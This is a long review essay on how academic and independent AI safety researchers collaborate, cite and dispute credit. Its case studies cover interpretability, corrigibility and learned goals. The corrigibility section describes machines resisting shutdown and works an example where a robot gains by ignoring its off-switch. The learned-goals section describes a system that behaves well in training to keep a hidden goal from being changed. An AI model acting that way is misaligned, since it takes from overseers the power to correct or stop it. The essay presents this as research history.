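The formula has no category for authors who published in both fields, and they made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller can't have left them out, because homophily would then have been 100%. Under their scoring rule, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, so can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author. The calculation must have assigned mixed authors to one field or the other. Roytburg and Miller are therefore wrong to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", because many of those people had worked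 on both.

To check that the figure was not due to chance, they compared the network with two kinds of random network, or null models:

- **Label shuffle:** keep all the links and deal out the safety and ethics labels again at random.
- **Degree-preserving rewire:** keep each author's number of links and redraw at random whom the links go to.

They ran each test about 1,000 times, and fewer than one run in a hundred produced homophily as high as the real figure, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But neither test accounts for how authors got their labels. A joint paper counts towards both co-authors' scores and pulls them towards the same field, and for someone with only two papers it is about half the record. Co-authors would therefore tend to share a label even if they had chosen each other without regard to field. Shuffling and rewiring both remove this effect from the random networks,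 which makes the real network look more divided than they do. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

### The people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two fields. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of one safety author and one ethics author, and noted who was on it. The top 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of these chains. In their abstract, they write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the results are for authors, not papers.

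| Best-connected authors | Share of chains in the real network | With labels shuffled | With links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With the labels shuffled, the top 5% still carried 86.4%, compared with 88.1% under the real labels. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone, and very little from safety and ethics. The same is true of what Roytburg and Miller call the network's fragility. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 5% fell to 50.8% with the real labels and 47.5% with shuffled ones.

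Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance is also hard to interpret. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. But the appendix to their preprint gives figures of 15.0% for pairs within ethics and 23.6% for pairs within safety, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics. The two fields are probably separate to some degree, but much of the pattern comes from safety researchers being closely connected and ethics researchers being scattered.

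Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how papers on AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's field. They took 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, this time including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to rate how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two. By these ratings, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

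The researchers classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they gave the label to any paper with low ratings, which would include a paper on noisy data that had no reason to discuss discrimination. The ratings are also rough. Agreement between the model and the researchers was modest at first, and rose partly because the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings.

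Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, contained attempts to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to contain them. Any quarrels about the field's origins that keep the two sides apart seldom appear in formal papers. They may be more common on social media and forums, which the study does not cover.

Another 59 papers brought the two fields together, often on the question of whose values a system should follow. None of them was about robustness to attacks, though about a fifth of the disengaged papers were. Robustness helped make AI safety look like a broad field in the 2025 review, but it seems to do little to connect safety with ethics.

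### Universities and independent researchers

None of these figures measures how separate university researchers are from independent ones. A paper by someone at MIRI and a professor at Berkeley would count as a link within safety, as would a paper by two professors. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where independent researchers publish much of their work. They had practical reasons for excluding preprints, such as the risk of counting a paper twice if it later appeared at a conference.

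Two other collections show how much the results depend on which sources are searched. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its maker gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, then had a language model pick out those on safety. *Researching Alignment Research*, by Kirchner and colleagues (2022), included the Alignment Forum and found about three posts there for every paper. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in papers.

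| Count | Where the items came from | Safety items |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Mostly peer-reviewed papers found by keyword | 383 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | An earlier collection, plus preprints from laboratories and individuals | 1,780 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2,182 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2,874, plus 609 mixed |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers linked by citations | Nearly 4,000 |
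| Kirchner and colleagues | Preprints and the Alignment Forum | 707 papers and 2,138 posts |

The totals cover different years, so they can't all be compared directly. Still, estimates such as Gavin Leech's depend on how much academic work is relevant to alignment, so they could change a lot with the choice of collection. The maker of the citation database admits that it under-represents blog posts. He also thinks most of the papers in it are insubstantial and that their writers mainly wanted to build academic reputations, so he would presumably give many of them little weight.

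*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) has the best breakdown by type of institution. It compares universities with companies, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability made up 14% of the universities' work on generative AI and 20% of the companies'. The study gives no separate figure for independent researchers.

*Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. According to MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment work during or since the programme, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Alumni who had published may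 have been more likely to reply, which would inflate the 68% figure. The published results don't show how many respondents co-wrote work with someone at a university.

Nobody seems to have counted how often academic papers cite forum posts. Burden et al. cite several in their history, but that is one chapter on a subject much discussed on the forum. Ordinary citation databases would be a poor source for such a count. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complains that neither site makes its posts easy to cite in a paper. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, began listing some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, and a commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* suggested that it had found them because academics had cited them. If so, it would miss posts that academics had used without citing, which matter most in a dispute over credit.

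### A study that would measure the gap

A researcher could measure this gap by collecting alignment papers, preprints and substantial forum posts on the same topics, and recording where each author worked at the time. Labelling authors by employer instead of by their papers' subjects would avoid the problem with Roytburg and Miller's labels.

Homophily would need careful interpretation, because independent researchers are probably a minority. If a share u of authors work at universities and a share i are independent, and they choose co-authors at random, the expected homophily is about

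u² + i²

If 90% of authors were at universities and 10% were independent (invented figures), chance alone would put 82% of co-author pairs in the same group (0.81 + 0.01). Homophily of 83.1% would then mean almost no separation. With two groups of equal size, chance would give only 50%, so the same figure would mean much more. It would be clearer to compare the number of mixed papers with the number expected by chance within each topic and year. Otherwise, independents' preference for theory could look like reluctance to work with professors.

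To study citations, the researcher could search the papers' reference lists for the forums' web addresses. The researcher could then compare how often academics cite formal papers by independent researchers and similar papers by academics from the same conference and year, to see whether they overlook independent researchers' papers or mainly their posts. Comparing each post with any later paper that presented the same idea would help to show whether academics had missed the idea or credited someone else for it.

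MATS already has some of the data. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker with 584 entries from later cohorts that records each fellow's paper and citation counts. Someone could add the employers of the fellows' co-authors to check how many fellows went on to publish with university researchers. Papers written with a fellow's own mentor would need a separate count, because the programme arranged those partnerships.

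## Interpretability, corrigibility and learned goals as test cases

Following particular ideas as they passed between the forums and the universities can help explain why two people with the same problem never worked on it together, which counts of joint papers can't do. Someone may have felt cheated of credit or not known about earlier work. The two sides may also have published in different places or wanted different things from the research.

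All four causes contributed to the dispute over interpretability, in which university researchers publicly complained that newcomers from AI safety were reinventing their methods. The name "alignment", the idea of corrigibility and the worry about learned goals passed between the two sides with much less conflict.

### What "mechanistic" means

Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks now call their work "mechanistic", a word for which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings:

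- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from its input to its output.
- **Broad technical:** any research on a network's insides.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The narrow cultural meaning depends on who wrote a paper, regardless of method. Jacob Andreas, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, wondered in 2024 whether the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network". In the invented studies below, the label can change while the experiment stays the same. "Older community" means researchers who came to interpretability through natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

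| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the older community changes a value inside a model and sees its answer change | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone from the older community finds an internal value that rises with plural nouns | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A newcomer from AI safety finds the same value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
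| Someone from the older community only compares the model's inputs and outputs | No | No | No | Yes |

### Two communities with one subject

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing detailed studies of how neural networks handle grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society. The ACL gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020.

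That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began using the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public. He was studying models that classify images. Researchers usually explained such models with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's answer, but they had begun to doubt that these maps were reliable. Olah has said he wanted a name that distinguished his approach from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that his approach was new and important in computer vision. Machine learning researchers paid little attention to language at the time. At one leading conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

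In 2021 Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which the older community had been studying for about five years. Many who followed them came from outside NLP or even machine learning, drawn by the argument that understanding these models could reduce existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

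Many NLP researchers didn't know that this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken the older community's absence from the forums as a lack of interest. The reading lists on language models in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a student could finish a list without learning that earlier work existed.

### Probing and patching

The older community's best-known method was probing. A researcher might use it to find out if a model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

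1. The researcher gives the model thousands of sentences, having already marked each subject as singular or plural.
2. For each sentence, the researcher records the activations at one layer of the model, which are a long list of numbers.
3. The researcher trains a small separate program, the probe, to guess "singular" or "plural" from those numbers.
4. The researcher tests the probe on new sentences.

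If the probe does well, the information is somewhere in the activations. But a powerful probe may do well by learning the task itself. In some badly designed studies, probes appeared to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check, which was to train the same probe on a control task in which each word has a random label that the model can't have learned. They measured

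selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a made-up example, a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control task. Its selectivity is the difference, 4 points, so its success is weak evidence about the model. A simple probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points and gives better evidence.

Even a selective probe can't show that the model uses the information. Activation patching is one way to test whether it does. A researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinets" and again on "The keys to the cabinets", then copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the model now continues with "are" instead of "is", that activation affects its choice of verb.

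Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020. In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, credited it to a 2022 paper. He also classed patching as mechanistic but not the 2022 paper, even though that paper used patching. The error is small, but it clearly misplaces credit in a document that many newcomers read first.

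The newcomers later trained their own probes. They also used sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts in a model's activations without specifying them in advance. Both methods faced the old objection that a model may contain information it doesn't use. In 2024 researchers proposed checking the autoencoders' results by intervening on the model, as NLP researchers had done with probes in 2018 and 2021. The newcomers had therefore repeated an argument as well as a method, and probably wasted some time doing so.

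Some of their work was new, however. Components called induction heads help a model that has read "ABABA" predict "B" by locating an earlier "A" and what came after it. Earlier researchers had described such components one at a time, while the Anthropic team explained how pairs of them work together. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the discovery excited the older community too.

### The complaints of 2023

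The quarrel became public when the newcomers started publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained on Twitter that one paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Andreas joked that it was that time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Another researcher complained about people who study language models without engaging with the ACL literature.

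There is little evidence of a general quarrel. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote about half a dozen social media posts. Both had published in the older tradition, although they consulted Olah and Nanda. Some of the posts were milder than the short quotations suggest. Belinkov began by calling the paper important. Yoav Artzi, whom they quote as saying that specific work was "not new", had written that an ability of language models was probably not new, and he acknowledged that recent models were probably much better at it. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the newcomers' papers missed a direct precedent.

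Belinkov's complaint also combined two problems. One is that leaving out a precedent denies somebody credit, which a citation can fix. The other is that readers can't tell whether a new method is an improvement if the paper omits a better baseline, and only another experiment can fix that.

### A critic inside AI safety

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a similar charge in a series of forum posts in 2023. Casper counted himself a member of the AI safety interpretability community, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider defending his territory. He said he had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He had also co-written a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks. Only four of its 21 subsections drew significantly on the safety community's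 work, and only one was about circuits, the groups of connected components that Olah's approach looks for.

Casper's most detailed example concerned neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied how networks mix up such information, which they called "entanglement". Sanjeev Arora and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the different meanings of a word lie in "superposition" in the numbers a model uses to represent it. Olah's group later called the neurons "polysemantic" and also used "superposition". Two groups then studied much the same problem under different names, and Casper said the terminology had confused him and held him back.

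He did not think Olah's group was ignorant of the earlier research. Its 2020 article mentioned work on entanglement without citing any, and he considered a 2022 paper from the same circle much more thorough. Readers who started with the 2020 article may still have been unaware of the earlier research.

Some of his other comparisons were looser. He likened explaining a network to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to fit given examples. He also called detecting deceptive AI almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. One commenter thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the first comparison. Another objected to the second because deception depends partly on how a model reasons, and a deceptive model's behaviour need not change as sharply as that of a model with a trojan.

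In a longer reply, a commenter defended reinvention, arguing that researchers often use different words for the same topic, that two people who publish on one topic are seldom doing the same technical work, and that starting from scratch can help a field. The commenter wrote that Casper would have a better case if he could name a result that somebody had claimed as new and the earlier paper that contained it. That is a reasonable standard. The program synthesis comparison doesn't meet it. The history of activation patching comes closer, but the error there was a wrong attribution, not a false claim to have invented the method.

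Other commenters agreed with Casper. One saw the same habit in research on how machines can learn people's values, and suspected that the safety community had overlooked a line of papers by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. The three had developed a way to test whether a simple description of a network correctly predicts what happens when someone changes its internal activations. Safety researchers had just introduced a closely related method.

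Casper also disagreed with other researchers about the aim of interpretability work, and even perfect citations would not have settled that. In a May 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, he said that he cared mostly about finding and fixing faults in models, while most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding.

### Amodei's history

Two years later, Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gave a history of interpretability centred on Olah. In its account, researchers studied image models from 2014 to 2020, and then Amodei, Olah and others founded Anthropic and applied the approach to language in 2021. They found that most neurons mixed many concepts, and later used sparse autoencoders to separate more than 30 million concepts in one commercial model. The essay does not mention the NLP researchers who had been studying language models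 since 2016.

Amodei told this history to persuade other companies to spend more on interpretability, scientists to join the field and governments to require more openness. He also advertised jobs at Anthropic. He made a fairly modest claim for Olah, calling him "one of the first to attempt a truly systematic research program", and warned that his own views reflected what he had seen at companies where he had worked. In his footnotes, he wrote that attempts to explain neural networks are nearly as old as the networks themselves, and he credited Arora and colleagues with the basic idea of superposition. Only for readers who check the footnotes does this answer part of Casper's complaint.

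In another footnote, Amodei himself complained that mechanistic interpretability sometimes met "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He was concerned by reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that seemed to be pretexts, though he didn't give the reasons and acknowledged that the reports might be wrong. The field's main workshop was held at ICML in 2024, at the equally prominent NeurIPS in 2025, and at ICML again in 2026, so any resistance did not keep it out of the leading conferences for long.

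### How the two communities came together

By the time Amodei wrote this, the two communities were already mixing, partly because of money. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that effective altruist charities had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability and that students were eager to work on it. Many in the older community began to call their own work mechanistic to show that they were part of the discussion. The newcomers also had a reason to move closer, since conferences offered them a wider audience. The ACL's rules on preprints had discouraged them from submitting to its conferences, but it had removed this obstacle by 2024.

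*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) later brought together people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Casper, Nanda and three people from Anthropic were co-authors. The review appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. It is good evidence that university and independent researchers could work together, but weaker evidence that the older community had set aside its complaints, because none of the people whose complaints Saphra and Wiegreffe quoted co-wrote it.

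Better evidence on that point came later the same year in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which described a competition to measure progress in mechanistic interpretability. Entrants had to find the parts of a model that cause a given behaviour, or translate its activations into features people can understand. Belinkov, who had complained about the newcomers in 2023, helped run this contest in their subject at the older community's workshop.

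Saphra herself co-wrote a survey with Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Her other co-authors include Bengio, whose work on entanglement Casper had cited, and Hassan Sajjad, who studied individual neurons in language models before the newcomers arrived. Their history begins decades before Olah, with research by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969 and Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. They include both probing and Olah's circuits, and report that scattered communities "increasingly converged" under one term, but they leave out the quarrel of 2023. It makes sense for a group of former rivals to write a history that credits everybody, and this one also seems fairly accurate.

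*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the newcomers, when accused of rediscovering earlier work, argued that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how a model behaves. It adds that many researchers now class probing as a mechanistic method, though the technique is older than the term "mechanistic". Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

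The number of people involved has grown quickly. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that the field's main workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Some of this growth is probably due to language models. The share of submissions with a single author rose from 9% to 24%, and these papers contained more text that a detector judged to be AI-written. The totals are therefore poor evidence of how many academics have joined.

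These examples suggest that joint work became more common after the complaints of 2023, so disputed credit probably didn't block collaboration. But nobody has counted, and joint work might have grown faster without the quarrel. Ignorance and separate venues explain more of the original trouble. The newcomers' reading lists left out the older work, and the older community didn't read the forums. Both problems eased once the two groups attended the same conferences.

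Differences in aims have lasted longer. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting that the companies Anthropic and Goodfire held for academics and people from industry, Potts (2025) advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Two years earlier, the safety community had been accused of overlooking his papers. He gave this advice because he could not yet point to a case in which interpretability had made AI much safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, the company fixed it without studying the model's internal mechanisms. Potts also thought a broader field would attract more of his colleagues.

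Mechanistic interpretability's reputation is still tied to its newer members. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field "deeply associated" with Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism, though increasingly common in academic labs. It also describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific explanation of neural networks, and a pragmatic one, which wants methods that work in particular cases. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* planned the 2026 workshop around this debate. People in either camp may have come from NLP or from the forums.

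### A name from Berkeley

MIRI seems to have got the word "alignment" from an academic, Stuart Russell. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, recalls that Russell suggested it in 2014, when the institute still called its subject "Friendly AI".

The documents fit his memory. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from October 2014, refers to "Friendly AI research". In November, Russell wrote in an online discussion that researchers should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". MIRI's next research agenda had "Aligning" in its title, as did Soares and Fallenstein's later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. This order doesn't prove that Russell suggested the word, because he and MIRI were in contact and either could have used it first in conversation.

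Bensinger's account is more credible because it credits someone outside his own organisation. But MIRI also benefited, since a link with a famous professor made its subject look more respectable. If Bensinger is right, people who call Yudkowsky the founder of AI alignment are using a name for the field that Russell supplied. This doesn't affect who first worked on the problem, and neither Yudkowsky nor Russell appears to have disputed the term.

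### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) presented the problem at a workshop of AAAI's annual conference. Three of its four authors, including Yudkowsky, worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Like Omohundro, they expected a machine with almost any goal to resist being switched off. They examined adjusting the machine's goals so that it would achieve them equally well whether or not anyone pressed its shutdown button. But such a machine would also have no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

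At Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell took up the problem in "The Off-Switch Game" (2016). They cited the MIRI paper but tried a different solution, a robot that is uncertain what the person wants, as in Russell's assistance games. Let U be the value to the person of some action the robot is considering. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the person decide. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

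E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never loses by leaving the person in control of the switch. In an invented example, the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 5, because the person will stop the action when it is harmful.

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth (0.5 × 0.6 × 10) − (0.5 × 0.4 × 6) = 1.8, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch. A robot that is certain the action is good also gains nothing by waiting.

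Ryan Carey answered in a 2017 paper for MIRI, which showed that the robot could lose its reason to obey if a programmer made a mistake in describing what people might want. He compared this with the difficulties in the 2015 paper. The disagreement was partly about aims. The Berkeley researchers wanted a machine that would accept correction because it was learning what people valued, whereas MIRI wanted one that would accept correction even if this learning had gone wrong.

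University researchers have continued to use the idea of corrigibility and credit its source. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) addressed it at a peer-reviewed conference on uncertainty in AI. Nayebi (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, restated the five requirements of Soares and colleagues (2015) at another AAAI workshop. The 2015 paper was easy to find and cite because it had a conventional format and a place on an academic programme.

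The word "corrigibility" caused a small priority dispute on the Alignment Forum. A post credited Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, with coining it. Yudkowsky objected that he remembered coining it himself, though he admitted that his memory was unreliable. An old Facebook thread showed that Miles had suggested the word, and Yudkowsky accepted this but distinguished the name from the idea. He had written that he usually avoided pressing such claims because the truth about how much of the field he had invented did not look good for the field. This suggests that he saw his own prominence partly as a sign of how few others had worked on the problem.

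### Learned goals

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published "Risks from Learned Optimization" in 2019, as a preprint and as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. They argued on theoretical grounds that training might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own. Training rewards good results, so a system may do well while pursuing a different goal that happens to produce those results in training. The difference would appear only when conditions changed. In the worst case, the system would understand that it was in training and behave well to keep its goal from being altered.

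Two papers in 2022 provided experiments. In one, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, David Krueger and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal. The researchers called this "goal misgeneralisation" and presented their work at ICML.

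The second paper, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, gave further examples. In one, a program learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed it anyway and kept losing points.

Both groups cited Hubinger and colleagues but changed the vocabulary to "misgeneralisation", which is close to a term that machine learning researchers already know. Casper had complained about new names that cut readers off from an older literature. This new name made an idea from a forum easier for academics to recognise, and the citations pointed readers to its source.

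The experiments support only part of the 2019 argument. They show that a program can learn the wrong goal, but the program in the coin game didn't hide that goal to protect it. Someone who reads only the 2022 papers may therefore accept that the problem is real without seeing why Hubinger and colleagues thought it so dangerous.

### Why these ideas met less resistance

| Case | Disputed credit | Ignorance of earlier work | Different venues | Different aims |
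|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Public complaints in 2023 | Common among newcomers | A serious obstacle until mid-2023 | Still a source of disagreement |
| The name "alignment" | None known | No sign of it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Corrigibility | Only over who suggested the word | Berkeley cited MIRI | Little effect, since MIRI used an academic workshop | Some, over whether the machine must be learning correctly |
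| Learned goals | None known | Both 2022 papers cited the 2019 one | Slight, since there was also a preprint | Some, over how much of the argument to test |

The newcomers to interpretability entered a field that already had specialists, a popular workshop and several years of papers on language models. By contrast, hardly any university researchers were working on corrigibility in 2015, so few had reason to feel overlooked. The people who took up ideas from MIRI and the forum also tended to know where those ideas came from. Krueger had been worried about extinction since 2013, and Lee Sharkey, one of Langosco's co-authors, later led the joint review of open problems in interpretability.

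The three quieter cases are probably not typical, because such cases are easy to find only when the later researchers cited the earlier ones. If an academic published an idea from a forum without citing it, or thought of it independently, the overlap could easily go unnoticed. A fairer comparison would start with a list of forum ideas, chosen without knowing what became of them, and look for each one in later academic papers.

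## What researchers say about working across the divide

In 2022 David Krueger urged several alignment researchers outside universities to write up their work and submit it to machine learning conferences. He described these conversations on LessWrong in 2023. Transformer later summarised the three reasons he heard for not doing so: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

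None of the reasons people gave was about credit, and Krueger had an answer to each. He said that strangers might have useful expertise and that machine learning researchers were taking safety more seriously than before. People who didn't know how to write papers could learn, or hire somebody who did. If nobody wanted to, funders could make grants depend on work that outsiders could read.

He also offered a more cynical explanation, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a research topic, because anyone who wants to work on it has to talk to the people already there, and more skilled competitors are less likely to turn up and make their work obsolete. When commenters objected, he said he wasn't accusing anyone of doing this on purpose.

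Krueger called his account brief and stylised, and it covered only a few conversations. Transformer's summary says non-academic researchers "tend to list" these reasons, which makes the account sound more like a survey. Krueger was also a professor trying to persuade people to work the way academics do, so they may have given him their most polite reasons.

### What a paper costs

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, gave the fullest defence of not publishing formally. After two years of full-time work on alignment, he had written no peer-reviewed papers about it, and he said the decision was not a close one. He divided a researcher's work into figuring things out, explaining them to people worried about existential risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. He thought the last was worth some time, but leaned towards thinking the community already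 spent too much on it. For some projects, he argued, getting a paper into a conference could halve the time left for everything else or push people towards a different topic.

Byrnes also doubted that conference papers reached many more readers. He thought a blog post without jargon might do as well in far less time, and anyone who needed a citable source could post a preprint. He wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them questions about their papers. One neuroscientist told him he might be the first person, apart from the referees and the writer's collaborators, to have read a paper closely.

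Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive. Most people do not email strangers, and those without a doctorate need some other evidence that they are worth listening to. They can also convince themselves that they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly have told them that someone else had already done the work.

The same commenter argued that Byrnes was weighing the wrong things, because most of the benefit of a paper goes to people other than its writer. In the earlier model of publication, a paper took an independent researcher on a grant 20 days more than it returned in credit. If other researchers together gained more than 20 days from the paper, the field would still be better off with it. Krueger's proposal for grants would close the gap by making academic credit worth more to the writer. If the chances of getting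 credit stayed the same, the paper would be worthwhile for the writer once that credit was worth more than 60 days.

One reader pointed out that thousands of academics already depend on producing papers, and asked what another dozen would add. Someone else replied that those thousands were not being paid to work on the right things. Byrnes's point about lost research time still holds, since a funder can make people write papers without knowing whether the papers are worth the research time they take up.

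Preprints seemed like a compromise, but commenters disagreed about how easy they were to publish. Some believed that moderators at the main preprint server did not want forum posts. Others thought the moderators had rejected only hastily reformatted posts, and linked to fairly unpolished alignment papers that had got through. One person who had helped turn two forum projects into preprints said that both needed a lot of rewriting, and that it was worth it.

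### Whether forum posts put credit at risk

A commenter rejected Krueger's idea of a moat, arguing that posting only on LessWrong leaves you "vulnerable to having your ideas stolen" and certainly brings fewer citations and less recognition. A researcher who wanted to protect a position would therefore publish formally.

The commenter gave no example of a stolen idea and did not offer the risk of theft as a reason anyone avoided academics. The commenter thought Krueger's contacts had told him their real reasons, and that either academic publishing really was too burdensome or people exaggerated the burden because writing in that style is boring and frustrating.

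Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky had a "grudge against academia" that had held alignment back, even in work unconnected with MIRI, because his influence had made it a wider norm. If so, his attitudes may matter more than any dispute over his title as the field's founder. But the commenter offered no evidence, and none of the three reasons Krueger reported involved Yudkowsky. MIRI itself took its work on corrigibility to an academic workshop in 2015, which is hard to reconcile with a simple refusal to deal with universities.

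### How each side describes the other

Celia Ford heard from both sides for her article on AI safety's insularity, which Transformer published on 4 December 2025. She quoted two university researchers, Krueger and Naomi Saphra. Her other named sources were Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI; Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center; Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research; and Alex Altair, an independent researcher. She also quoted unnamed former OpenAI staff.

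The academics talked mostly about distrust. Besides Saphra's comparison with religious recruiting, Ford quoted a forum post in which Krueger wrote that some established researchers place LessWrong's members at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel very confident. They held this view partly because of claims they considered unsupported, such as that AI systems will be rational agents. Safety itself no longer seems to put academics off. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and said that academia had no shortage of students for it.

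Some of the distrust comes from how forum posts are written. A reader of Krueger's post had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the writer and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the article was wrong. A machine learning researcher with an academic background agreed that papers are often written to impress reviewers, but still found LessWrong harder to understand. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested an experiment in which people would rate the same content as a preprint and as a forum post, which would help separate distrust of the format from distrust of the writer.

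Researchers outside universities complained to Ford mainly about time. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Hilton said that people who expect human-level machines within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Altair instead described the difficulty of choosing people for his new team. He had to vet applicants he didn't know, while someone he already knew was "just so much easier". Such a preference for acquaintances would keep two groups apart even if each thought highly of the other.

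To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor who already has to satisfy journal reviewers may not want to prove themselves again on a forum.

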